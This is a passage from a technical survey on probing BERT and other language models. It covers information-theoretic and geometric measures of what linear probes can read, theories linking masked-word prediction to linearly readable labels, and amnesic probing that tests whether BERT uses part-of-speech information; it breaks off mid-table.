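An ideal reader, which can perform any calculation, can't learn more about the tags $T$ from BERT's vectors than from the sentence $S$, because BERT computes the vectors from $S$ alone. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$.

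The vectors can't contain less information than the sentence either, provided that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. The ideal reader could then recover the sentence from its vectors, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal.

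The same proof applies to an untrained BERT, whose random weights are just as unlikely to give two sentences identical vectors. The gap in mutual information between trained and untrained BERT is therefore exactly zero for every task and every layer above the embeddings.

Real probes are not ideal readers. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, split a probe's expected loss into three parts:

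$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones $p$. The first two terms are the same for the trained and untrained networks, so the whole difference in loss comes from the last. In this decomposition, pre-training makes the true probabilities easier for the probe to approximate.

Pimentel and colleagues measured how much uncertainty about a word's tag remained after a probe used the word's vector. In English, tags had 3.61 bits of uncertainty to begin with. Multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits and static fastText vectors left 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits for BERT. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText only 0.23. BERT's vectors identify the word as well as its context, so an ideal probe could never do worse with BERT than with fastText, and the negative gain in Turkish must come from the probes.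 BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

#### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered such a definition. They replace the ideal reader with a fixed family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can achieve:

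$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right].$$

The usable information is the number of bits by which seeing $X$ lowers this uncertainty below the lowest the same family can reach without $X$. Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but most readers can work out the topic only from the plain text.

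The pairs of instruments in the section on inference show that usable information can rise while mutual information stays the same. Two numbers are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is whether they match. A linear probe that receives only these numbers can't do better than guessing, so the usable information is 0 bits. If a network also outputs their product, the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the ideal reader can multiply the two numbers itself.

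*Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality because computing a feature can make existing information more usable without creating new information. Hewitt and colleagues note that giving every sentence its own whole number preserves as much mutual information as BERT does, although nobody would expect to read parts of speech from such a number. They accept the proof and conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

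*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revises the earlier framework that both researchers had helped develop. It defines information for a reader who starts with no knowledge of the task and learns from a limited number of examples. Under this definition, processing can add information, and a representation can mislead the reader. With very few labels, the reader overfit BERT's long vectors so badly that it did worse than if it had ignored them. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches usable information if the reader's models are too simple, and mutual information if they include the true one.

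Linear separability concerns usable information, because it specifies in advance that the probe extracting the information must be linear. The dispute mainly affects what people conclude from a gap between pre-trained and untrained BERT. A large gap shows that pre-training rearranged information so that a linear probe can extract it, and this would still be true if the gap disappeared with a larger probe or more labels.

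### Manifold capacity

A geometric measure avoids training a probe on the task labels. Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, treat all the vectors with one label as a single cloud, or manifold. They put each cloud at random on one side or the other of a hyperplane and ask how many dimensions $N$ are necessary for such divisions to succeed half the time. With $P$ clouds, the manifold capacity is

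$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N}.$$

Mamou and colleagues used 33 part-of-speech tags with 50 words each, or 1,650 vectors. If the clouds had no structure, the number of dimensions needed, $N$, would be half the number of vectors by Cover's theorem, or 825, and the capacity would be 33/825 = 0.04. If each cloud shrank to a single point, $N$ would be 16.5 and the capacity would be 2. Compact clouds that lie far apart therefore have a high capacity.

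For unmasked words, BERT's capacity for tags falls from layer to layer, but Liu and colleagues' linear probes became more accurate up to the middle layers. The results differ partly because capacity measures how easily hyperplanes can separate each tag's whole cloud of word vectors, including every unusual word, while a probe's accuracy depends on how well it predicts the tags of new words. As context changes each word's vector, the clouds spread out and overlap more.

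Context has the opposite effect on ambiguous words. For 25 words with at least three possible tags, such as "back" and "close", capacity rose with depth and was highest in the middle layers. The overall decline in capacity hides this improvement, and overall tagging accuracy similarly understates the gain on ambiguous words.

On unmasked words, an untrained BERT had a lower capacity than the trained one, but a higher capacity than unstructured point clouds. The untrained network's capacity stayed roughly constant across layers while the trained network's fell, so the gap narrowed in the later layers. At masked positions, where the input doesn't reveal the word, the trained network's capacity rose with depth and the untrained network's fell, so the gap widened.

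The amount of training data can also reverse the trend across layers. When Mamou and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the unmasked words, accuracy rose through the layers with 80% of the data used for training but fell with 10%.

### Prompting a random GPT-2

The widest gap comes from a method that uses the network itself as the classifier. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word or name to classify, and read the label from its prediction of the next token. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained only a prefix, a series of 200 artificial token positions before the text, to steer the network towards the task. They compared this with ordinary probes on the same trained and random networks:

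| Method | Tags: trained | Tags: random | Gap | Entities: trained | Entities: random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 13.1% | 81.1 | 93.8% | 15.9% | 77.9 |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 38.8% | 50.7 | 87.8% | 29.8% | 58.0 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 47.9% | 46.1 | 88.4% | 35.9% | 52.6 |

Always choosing the most common label would score 12.6% on tags and 15.9% on entities, so prompting recovered almost nothing from the random network. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the prefix learns little of the task by itself.

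On a control task with random tags, however, prompting looked less selective than the linear probe, scoring 74.5% on the trained network against the probe's 48.8%. But on the random network, prompting scored only 7.7% and the probe 35.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that a control score depends on the network as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. Random layers had made memorising easier in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, but that experiment used trained embeddings, whereas Li and colleagues' random GPT-2 had none.

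The prefix used in prompting changes the computation inside the network, so prompting doesn't measure linear separability. The random GPT-2 scored 13.1% with prompting, but a linear probe on its last layer reached 38.8%, so its vectors contain some information about tags. Part of the 81-point gap therefore reflects how much harder a random network is to steer.

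## How predicting masked words makes unseen labels linearly readable

BERT scores each candidate for a masked word with a linear function of a transformed hidden state. If a label affects which words are likely in a position, training on word prediction therefore tends to put the hidden states of texts with different labels on opposite sides of a hyperplane. Three theorems make versions of this argument rigorous, but only under strong assumptions. Predicting the word itself may not be necessary, since BERTs trained to predict only a masked word's first letter, or a number computed from its letters, do about as well on many probes.

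### From word scores to a sentiment direction

At a masked position, a small prediction head turns the last hidden state $h$ into another vector of 768 numbers, $t$. The head then multiplies $t$ by each word's vector $e_w$, which is the same vector that the embedding table supplies at the input. Adding a constant $c_w$ for each word gives the score $e_w \cdot t + c_w$. To get probabilities, the softmax divides every word's exponentiated score by the same total, which cancels when one compares two words:

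$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = (e_a - e_b)\cdot t + (c_a - c_b).$$

The log-odds between any two words are therefore linear in $t$. Suppose each word vector had only two numbers, (2, 1) for "great" and (−2, 1) for "terrible", and the constants were zero. The values of $t$ below are also invented.

| Text before "It was [MASK]." | $t$ | Score of "great" | Score of "terrible" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
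| A warm and very funny film. | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| The film is dull. | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Log-odds of +2 mean that "great" is about 7.4 times as likely as "terrible". The second number in $t$ raises both scores equally, because both adjectives fit the slot, so it cancels in the comparison. Only the difference between the word vectors, (4, 0), affects the log-odds, and it defines a sentiment direction.

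BERT lowers its training loss by giving "great" more probability after favourable texts and "terrible" more after unfavourable ones. To do so, it has to move $t$ along the direction these two words define according to the text's sentiment, although training uses no sentiment labels. "Wonderful" and "awful" define another direction, which is close to the first if synonyms have similar vectors.

### Substitutes and parts of speech

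The words likely to fill a slot indicate its part of speech. In "she paid the parking [MASK]", likely words are "ticket", "fee" and "bill". In "the weather here is [MASK]", they are "warm", "cold" and "pleasant". The average score of the three nouns minus the average score of the three adjectives is again a linear function of $t$, and its direction is the difference between the two average word vectors. If each noun is 1,000 times as likely as each adjective in the first sentence, the function equals ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

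Probing experiments use unmasked text, in which the word "fine" is visible. The argument still holds because BERT's training includes random replacements. When training selects a position but doesn't mask it, the word there is equally likely to be the original or a random replacement. Suppose the context makes "fine" 5% likely. A random replacement is "fine" only once in 30,000 times, so the ideal prediction gives "fine" a probability of about 99.94% and divides the other 0.06% among the remaining words. Because a random replacement carries no information about the word it replaced, "ticket" is still 1,000 times as likely as "warm", as in the masked slot.

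A real network may estimate such small probabilities poorly, since only 3% of tokens fall into these two cases during training. But the loss still depends on these probabilities whenever the visible word is a random replacement.

### Where the derivation stops

A probe reads $h$, not $t$. The head computes $t$ from $h$ nonlinearly, by multiplying $h$ by a matrix, applying GELU (a smooth function that keeps large positive numbers and suppresses negative ones) and normalising the result. Two classes can therefore be linearly separable in $t$ even if they are not in $h$. Suppose one number in $h$, called $x$, is 1 or −1 for nouns and 0 for adjectives. No single threshold on $x$ separates the classes. But the head can compute GELU($x$) + GELU(−$x$), which is about 0.68 for nouns and 0 for adjectives, so a threshold on this sum separates them.

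The derivation also covers only the last layer. Residual connections carry much of each vector from layer to layer, so a direction that matters in the last layer may already exist in earlier ones, but the layers in between could also create it. The derivation can't explain why linear probes for parts of speech do best on BERT's middle layers.

Liu and colleagues found a more direct conflict in three versions of ELMo. They retrained the word-prediction classifier on each layer and compared its results with those of their linguistic probes. Layers that were better for predicting words generally gave worse probe results. Word prediction may be why the labels are readable at all, but the best layer for reading them is not the one that best predicts words.

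### Classification as sentence completion

The sentiment example turns classification into sentence completion. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) proved a bound based on this idea for left-to-right language models. They call a task natural if a linear classifier can solve it from the true probabilities of the next word. For film reviews, the classifier could give ":)" a weight of +1, ":(" a weight of −1 and every other word a weight of zero.

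More exactly, a task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if some classifier with all its weights between $-B$ and $B$ has an average loss of at most $\tau$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the language model's training loss exceeds the lowest possible value, and let $\gamma$ be roughly the share of the training text that resembles the task's text. A linear classifier on the model's predicted probabilities can then achieve

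$$\text{loss} \le \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

The proof first limits how much the classifier's loss can change when predicted probabilities replace the true ones. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the error in the probabilities by the excess training loss. Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for the worst case, in which the model makes all its mistakes on film reviews.

The bound is very loose in practice. If positive and negative words differ in probability by only 0.1, the weights have to be about 10 to give a confident score of 1. With $B=10$ and $\gamma=0.001$, the excess loss must be at most 0.00000005 to keep the second term below 0.1. Even with $\gamma=1$, it must be at most 0.00005. Real language models are very unlikely to come that close to the true distribution. The theorem supports the claim that better word prediction helps classification, but it can't be used to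 predict a probe's accuracy.

A probe also receives only 768 numbers, not a probability for every word. Saunshi and colleagues therefore proved a second bound for the average word vector, weighted by the predicted probabilities. This bound requires the task's classifier to give similar weights to words with similar vectors. They relate the average to the hidden state through the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, whose gradient with respect to the hidden state is exactly the average word vector. If the logarithm is a quadratic function of the hidden state, its gradient is linear, so a linear probe can do at least as well on the hidden state as on the average.

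For GPT-2, this linear relation holds only roughly. The best linear fit left 18% of the average vectors' squared length unexplained on IMDb and 28% on SST. Saunshi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on SST, both on the plain reviews and with a prompt such as "This movie is" added at the end:

| Input to the linear classifier | Plain review | With prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's final hidden state | 87.5% | 89.4% |
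| Average word vector | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Probabilities of up to 4 relevant words | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Random mixture of all word probabilities, 768 numbers | 67.5% | 76.4% |

Predicting sentiment from the probabilities of about 30 words comes within 5 points of using the full hidden state, which is good evidence for the completion account of sentiment. The prompt helps because adjectives such as "good" and "boring" are much likelier after "This movie is" than at the start of a new sentence. But the hidden state always does better than the average word vector, and the theory doesn't explain why. Saunshi and colleagues left BERT to future work.

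### Labels that separate a word from its context

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, assumed instead that once the label is known, the context gives no further information about the hidden word. This assumption can apply to masked words as well as next words. If it holds, the only useful thing to extract from the context for predicting the hidden word is the probability of each label.

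For example, take a language with three words and two parts of speech:

| | "ticket" | "fine" | "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the hidden word is a noun | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| If it is an adjective | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| If the context makes a noun 75% likely | 45% | 40% | 15% |

The last row is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second. A linear probe can recover the 75% by dividing the probability of "ticket" by 0.6. This works because the rows for nouns and adjectives differ. With $k$ labels, the $k$ rows must be linearly independent. If they are, the best prediction of the label is a linear function of the best prediction of the word, however complicated the relation between context and label is.

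Real text breaks the assumption. Even when the hidden word is known to be a noun, "parking" makes "ticket" more likely than "horse". Lee and colleagues therefore allow additional hidden variables, such as the topic, and some remaining dependence. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the probe's excess squared error is

$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{n} + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{CI}}^2 + \varepsilon_{\text{pre}}^2}{\beta^2}.$$

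Here $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, and $d$ is the number of entries in the prediction target, which would be 30,000 tokens for BERT. $\varepsilon_{\text{CI}}$ measures the remaining dependence between word and context, and $\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}$ measures how far the network is from the best possible word predictions. $\beta$ is large when the hidden word is strongly related to the label.

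With exact independence and perfect word prediction, only the first term remains, and $k$ replaces $d$. For 45 part-of-speech tags, that term is about 670 times smaller than with 30,000 tokens. This fits the finding that probes on trained networks need few labelled sentences. The theorem limits how detailed the extra variables can be, because it allows at most $d$ combinations of label and hidden variable. With 45 tags and 30,000 tokens, the limit is 666 topics.

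### Masked models on hidden Markov data

Wei, Xie and Ma (2021) studied masked language models directly in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, assuming that a hidden Markov model generates the text. In such a model, a hidden state changes from one position to the next with fixed probabilities, and each word depends only on the current state. Older tagging programs used these models with parts of speech as the states.

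Let $q$ be the vector of probabilities for the hidden states at a masked position, given all the other words. Let $E$ be a matrix whose columns give the word probabilities for each state. An ideal masked model outputs $Eq$. If the columns of $E$ are linearly independent, a linear map can recover $q$ from this output. So if a linear classifier can predict a label from $q$, another can predict it from the model's output. The theorem concerns labels that depend on the state just before the text begins, so it uses the model's prediction at a placeholder token added to the start. It also requires that the chain of states can reach every state and doesn't cycle, and that every state is possible at the start.

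The assumption about $E$ fails if two states produce words in the same proportions. For instance, if subjects and objects were always drawn from the same nouns with the same frequencies, a list of likely substitutes couldn't show which of the two was missing. Independent columns also require at least as many words as hidden states. Wei and colleagues expect real language to have more hidden states than words, because a state would have to record grammar, topic and much else at once.

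They relax the assumption in two ways. The first is prompt tuning, which adds trained vectors to the input and can rule out hidden states that are irrelevant to the task. Only the relevant columns then have to be independent, though the theorem also restricts which states can follow one another. The second gives the hidden Markov model a memory that stays fixed throughout the text while the grammatical state changes from word to word. In their example, "The cow in the pasture rolled on the grass happily", the memory could hold the subject, the location and the sentiment. A classifier with an attention step, which is no longer a linear probe on one vector, can then skip words such as "the" and read the memory from more informative positions.

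Wei and colleagues tested these results by training a small BERT-like model on artificial text with ten symbols. Prompt tuning beat a plain linear classifier for every number of hidden states from 4 to 30, by an especially large margin with more than ten states. On data with a memory, the attention classifier reached almost 100% accuracy.

### How well the four tasks fit

Part-of-speech tagging fits these assumptions best, because each label belongs to a single position, there are few labels, and each has its own set of likely words. Named entity recognition fits less well, because the ideal predictions in Wei and colleagues' analysis ignore the word at the position itself. In "[MASK] criticised the decision", the masked word could name a person, a government or a company, so the entity type can't be determined without seeing the name.

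Sentiment affects many words throughout a review, so it fits both the completion account and the memory model. However, the usual sentiment probe takes as input the CLS vector or an average over all token vectors, rather than a prediction at a well-chosen position.

Natural language inference is the worst fit for masked-word prediction. Its label describes a relation between two sentences and has little effect on which words are likely in either one. One could add a slot for "yes" or "no" between the sentences, but BERT's training text rarely contains such pairs. Ben-Zaken and colleagues' linear probe scored 42.4% on MNLI, which is about what one would expect if word prediction does little to make entailment linearly readable.

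The theorems alone also can't explain the gap. They give conditions under which a trained model does well, but they don't imply that an untrained one does badly, and random features can make some labels readable without training.

### Training on arbitrary properties of words

If word prediction is what makes labels readable, a less meaningful objective should make them harder to read. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT-base from scratch with five objectives on the same 2.7 billion tokens:

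- predicting the masked word
- detecting words that the program had shuffled or replaced
- predicting only the first character of the masked word
- adding up the character codes of the masked word and predicting the remainder after division by 5
- predicting a random number from 0 to 4 for each masked word

They then probed the CLS token of every layer with a small non-linear classifier, using 100,000 training sentences for each task. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer. The last task is to detect whether a noun or verb in the sentence has been replaced with another.

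| Training objective | Tense | Subject number | Swapped neighbours | Replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained BERT) | 63.8% | 67.4% | 50.1% | 50.6% |
| Masked word | 88.5% | 87.4% | 86.5% | 61.7% |
| Shuffled or replaced words | 87.8% | 88.7% | 91.3% | 59.6% |
| First character | 86.0% | 88.9% | 85.0% | 56.5% |
| Character codes | 88.7% | 89.1% | 82.7% | 54.0% |
| Random number | 72.1% | 74.3% | 68.9% | 50.4% |

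The model trained to predict character codes had the highest score on subject number, even though its training labels don't distinguish a regular noun's singular from its plural. The code for "s" is 115, a multiple of 5, so "dog" and "dogs" have the same remainder when their summed codes are divided by 5. To predict the remainder well, the network still has to narrow down which words could fill the gap, and grammar helps with that. Lee and colleagues' condition can't hold for 45 tags with only five output classes, but their theorem gives sufficient conditions, not necessary ones.

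Word prediction keeps a clear advantage only on detecting replaced words, which depends more on meaning. After fine-tuning, the model trained on masked words also scored higher on MNLI, with 81.4% against 76.8% for the character-code model and 67.5% for the random-number model. On SST-2, the scores were 90.6%, 87.9% and 81.7%, in the same order.

Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the data and the size of the model matter more than the objective. Their results for training on random numbers complicate this. In BERT-base, it gave much lower scores than the other objectives. But in a smaller version with eight blocks, it gave 86.1% on tense, compared with 85.9% for masked words, and 84.3% on subject number, compared with 86.7%, even though random numbers contain no information about language. Perhaps almost any training makes the CLS token collect more information from the other words, or perhaps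 an untrained eight-block model would score well too, but the study did not include one. Its untrained BERT-base scores come from earlier work by Jawahar and colleagues, so differences in set-up could also explain part of the gap between the trained and untrained BERT-base models.

### Training on shuffled sentences

The log-odds argument doesn't depend on word order. If "funny" anywhere in a text makes "great" more likely, a network can learn a sentiment direction from jumbled text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much a network can learn this way by training RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence shuffled so that none stayed in its place. For example, "she paid the parking fine" might become "parking she fine paid the". They then fine-tuned all the weights on normal sentences. PAWS tests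 whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning.

| Pre-training text | SST-2 | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Shuffled in groups of up to four words | 92.5% | 83.8% | 94.3% |
| Fully shuffled sentences | 90.4% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 83.2% | 71.9% | 58.6% |
| No pre-training | 82.0% | 65.7% | 56.6% |

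Fully shuffled text gave 72% of normal pre-training's benefit on SST-2 and 83% on MNLI. Drawing words at random by frequency removed most of the benefit, so the benefit depends mainly on which words occur together in a sentence. After training on the random-number objective, Alajrami and Aletras's BERT-base scored about the same on SST-2 and MNLI as a RoBERTa without any pre-training (last row).

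Fine-tuning can teach a network word order that it didn't learn in pretraining, so these scores don't measure what a linear probe could read from the frozen network. But Sinha and colleagues also probed for syntax, and in some cases the shuffled models nearly matched the normal one. The shuffled models did worse on syntax tests that use the model's own predictions instead of a trained classifier. A trained probe can therefore do well even when the network has learned much less about word order than one might assume.

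### Language modelling and supervised training

In another controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the ELMo architecture on the Penn Treebank with twelve tasks. One was language modelling and the other eleven used human annotations. They then fitted linear probes for nine target tasks and averaged the scores.

| Training | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.14 | 39.26 | 39.39 |
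| Finding the parts joined by "and" or "or" | 50.24 | 49.93 | 48.42 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 56.21 | 63.86 | 64.15 |
| CCG supertagging | 56.70 | 64.45 | 63.71 |
| Language modelling on the Penn Treebank | 66.53 | 65.91 | 65.82 |
| Language modelling on 800 million tokens | 64.40 | 79.05 | 77.72 |

At layer 1, the gap between the fully trained and untrained networks is 39.8 points. Language modelling on the Penn Treebank, which has only about a million words, accounts for 26.7 of them, and the larger corpus accounts for the other 13.1.

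Training on the small corpus greatly improved the network's word vectors at layer 0, but the layers above added nothing on average. Layer 1 scored higher than layer 0 only after training on 800 million tokens, when the gap was almost 15 points. A network apparently needs far more text to learn how context changes a word's role than to learn which words are alike.

With the same training text, language modelling was better on average than any supervised task, but only slightly ahead of supertagging at layer 1. Training on a task closely related to the target often worked better for that target. For example, supertagging and several other annotated tasks beat language modelling at classifying grammatical relations in web text. Predicting words has an advantage partly because it needs no annotation, so the training text can be hundreds of times larger.

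### When labels become readable during training

If labels become readable because they help to predict words, probe scores should rise as the training loss falls. *Probing Across Time* tests this with 62 checkpoints of a RoBERTa trained for a million steps. Linear probes for tags, entities and grammatical relations reached 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of training. In a pilot run, the loss had begun to level off after about 50,000 steps, or 5% of training. Scores on most tests of factual knowledge and common sense took more than half of the training to reach the 97% mark, and scores on many of the reasoning tests hardly improved.

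These probes used a weighted mixture of all layers, so they show when a label becomes readable somewhere in the network but not in which layer. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) found a larger difference between tasks in another series of RoBERTa checkpoints. Probes for parts of speech and syntax reached their best scores after 30 to 60 passes over the data, while those for named entities and semantic roles kept improving. The labels that became readable earlier also fit the theorems better, since a word's likely substitutes indicate its part of speech more reliably than its entity type. The order could also arise simply because a network encounters names less often than ordinary nouns and verbs.

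### A truth direction in a toy model

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) traced, weight by weight, how a linear direction emerges. They trained a one-layer transformer to predict the next token in sequences of two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. Each sequence had either two correct answers or two random ones. Checking the first fact therefore helps to predict the second, and can reduce the prediction loss by up to one bit when true and false sequences are equally common. The model first memorised the facts. Later in training, its hidden states began to separate true sequences from false ones linearly, although neither kind was labelled.

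The attention layer adds a vector for the predicted answer and subtracts one for the answer in the text. These cancel when the first fact is true, so true sequences have shorter vectors. Layer normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, which makes the part that true and false sequences share larger in the true ones. For example, if the shared part has a length of 1 and a false sequence adds an uncancelled part of length 2, normalisation shrinks the shared part to 1/√5, or about 0.45, in the false sequence but leaves it at 1 in the true one. A linear probe can then tell the two apart with a threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that in their model no linear separation exists at the answer token without normalisation.

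This matters for natural language inference because a linear probe can't normally test whether two things match. The toy model shows that a transformer can learn to make a match linearly readable if later words depend on it. Both BERT and the toy model have layer normalisation, but the toy model predicts next words rather than masked ones.

### Words and roles in ModernBERT

The derivation for masked slots doesn't explain how one vector for a whole sentence can show who did what to whom. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that such vectors combine words with grammatical roles. Each word has a vector $f$ and each role a vector $r$. The sentence vector is a linear transformation of the sum

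$$f_{\text{actor}}\otimes r_{\text{subject}} + f_{\text{see}}\otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{chef}}\otimes r_{\text{object}},$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Swapping "actor" and "chef" changes this sum, whereas it would leave a plain sum of word vectors unchanged. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can extract the word in any one role, so a linear probe for the subject must exist.

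Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to several models, including ModernBERT, a newer encoder in the BERT family. They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in ModernBERT's sentence vectors. They then calculated linear probes for subject, verb and object from the fitted formula, without training on labels. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones.

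Every sentence had the same structure, with the subject always the second word and the object the sixth, so the fitted roles could be word positions instead of grammatical roles. An untrained network also preserves some information about words and their positions, and Zhang and McCoy don't report a comparison with one in their main results. One could measure how much of this structure comes from pre-training by fitting the same formula to a ModernBERT with random weights and adding passive sentences, in which the subject is no longer the one who acts.

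## Whether BERT uses what a linear probe can read

A linear probe can read information from BERT's hidden layers that BERT may not need to predict words. When researchers remove information about parts of speech, BERT's predictions get worse, especially for function words such as "and" and "the". Removing some other labels that a probe reads well, such as phrase boundaries, has almost no effect.

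Probing results can support three different claims about a label such as "noun":

- **Readability:** a linear probe can predict the label from a layer.
- **Origin:** pre-training made the label easier to predict.
- **Use:** BERT's own predictions depend on the information.

Probe accuracy measures how well a linear probe can read the task labels from BERT's hidden states, and the gap over an untrained BERT tests whether that readability comes from training. Neither result shows that BERT uses the information, because nothing in BERT has to compute what the probe computes. This would be true even if BERT beat all 100 untrained copies in a significance test. For example, a probe can tag many words from an untrained BERT's vectors, although that model's own word predictions are random. To test use, an experimenter has to change the hidden states and measure how BERT's predictions change.

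### Information that the training task did not need

Networks can retain information that is useless for their training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on MNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish entailment from contradiction. They trained other encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense. They repeated this with pairs in which every subject, or every object, was singular. These are the results for an LSTM with averaged hidden states, where chance is 50%:

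| Property | Constant during training | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Number of the subject | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Number of the object | 75.5% | 76.1% |

The probe had one hidden layer. The words that carried the label differed between its training and test data, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors the encoders started with. When encoders trained on all of MNLI started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, holding tense constant made almost no difference (63.1% against 63.8%). Ravichander and colleagues did not probe untrained encoders, so random mixing of word vectors may account for some of the remaining accuracy.

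They also built an artificial task with strings of the letters a, b and c, in which one string entailed another if both began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe still detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this irrelevant information, so a label may be readable partly because the network has more capacity than the task needs.

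### Removing part-of-speech information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use in BERT-base. They removed a label from the last layer's hidden states and let BERT predict words from what was left. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden states.
2. Remove the part of every hidden state that lies along the classifier's weight vectors.
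3. Train a new classifier on the remainder and repeat, until no classifier beats the majority class by more than one point.

For a single weight vector $\theta$, the second step multiplies each hidden state by

$$P = I - \frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}.$$

Once the classifier's directions are removed from the hidden states, it gives every state the same score. Each pass removes one direction per label, so 20 passes with 12 part-of-speech tags remove 240 directions. Removing that many could hurt BERT whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

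The table shows the results at masked positions. The intact BERT predicted 57.0% of words correctly on the data for the first three rows and 57.7% on the data for the other rows.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 part-of-speech tags | 84.4% | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| 45 part-of-speech tags | 78.3% | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
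| Grammatical relations | 71.2% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Entity types | 90.7% | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.5% | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.2% | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |

Removing the 12 tags lowered performance by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 for random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses information about parts of speech. The row for grammatical relations doesn't show whether BERT uses them, because the number of directions removed exceeds the 768 dimensions of the vectors. Both versions probably had no information left and always predicted the same word.

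Probe accuracy predicted use poorly for entity types and phrase starts. The entity probe was only 4.6 points above the majority class, but removing entity types lowered word accuracy by 9.3 points. The phrase-start probe was 26.3 points above the majority class, but removing phrase starts lowered word accuracy by only 0.8 points. On unmasked words, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a label's probe accuracy and its importance (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence by itself, because with six labels a correlation would have had to be about 0.9 to be significant.

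Removing the 12 tags mainly hurt BERT's predictions of function words. Accuracy at masked positions dropped from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and" and "final" for "a". This fits the earlier log-odds argument about parts of speech. Nouns may suffer less because the sentence's topic still makes particular nouns more likely after the tag is removed.

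#### Removal from earlier layers

BERT can partly rebuild information removed from an early layer. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT unmasked words, removed information about the 12 tags from one of the first seven layers, and then probed the layers above it. Probe accuracy was 6 to 13 points lower than usual, compared with 17 to 46 points lower after removal from a later layer.

The layers where a label is easiest to read are not always those where removing it does the most harm. At masked positions, removing the tags hurt word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read them accurately only towards the last layers. With unmasked words, a probe could read the tags from every layer, but removing them did the most damage at layer 11, with a loss of 41 points. That conflicts with the idea that tagging matters mainly in the early layers.

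### A more precise removal

INLP can destroy information other than the label. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The second is +1 or −1 and represents some other property that BERT needs. The first equals the second plus 1 for a noun, or the second minus 1 for a verb.

| Word | Original vector | After one INLP pass | After two passes | After removing the difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
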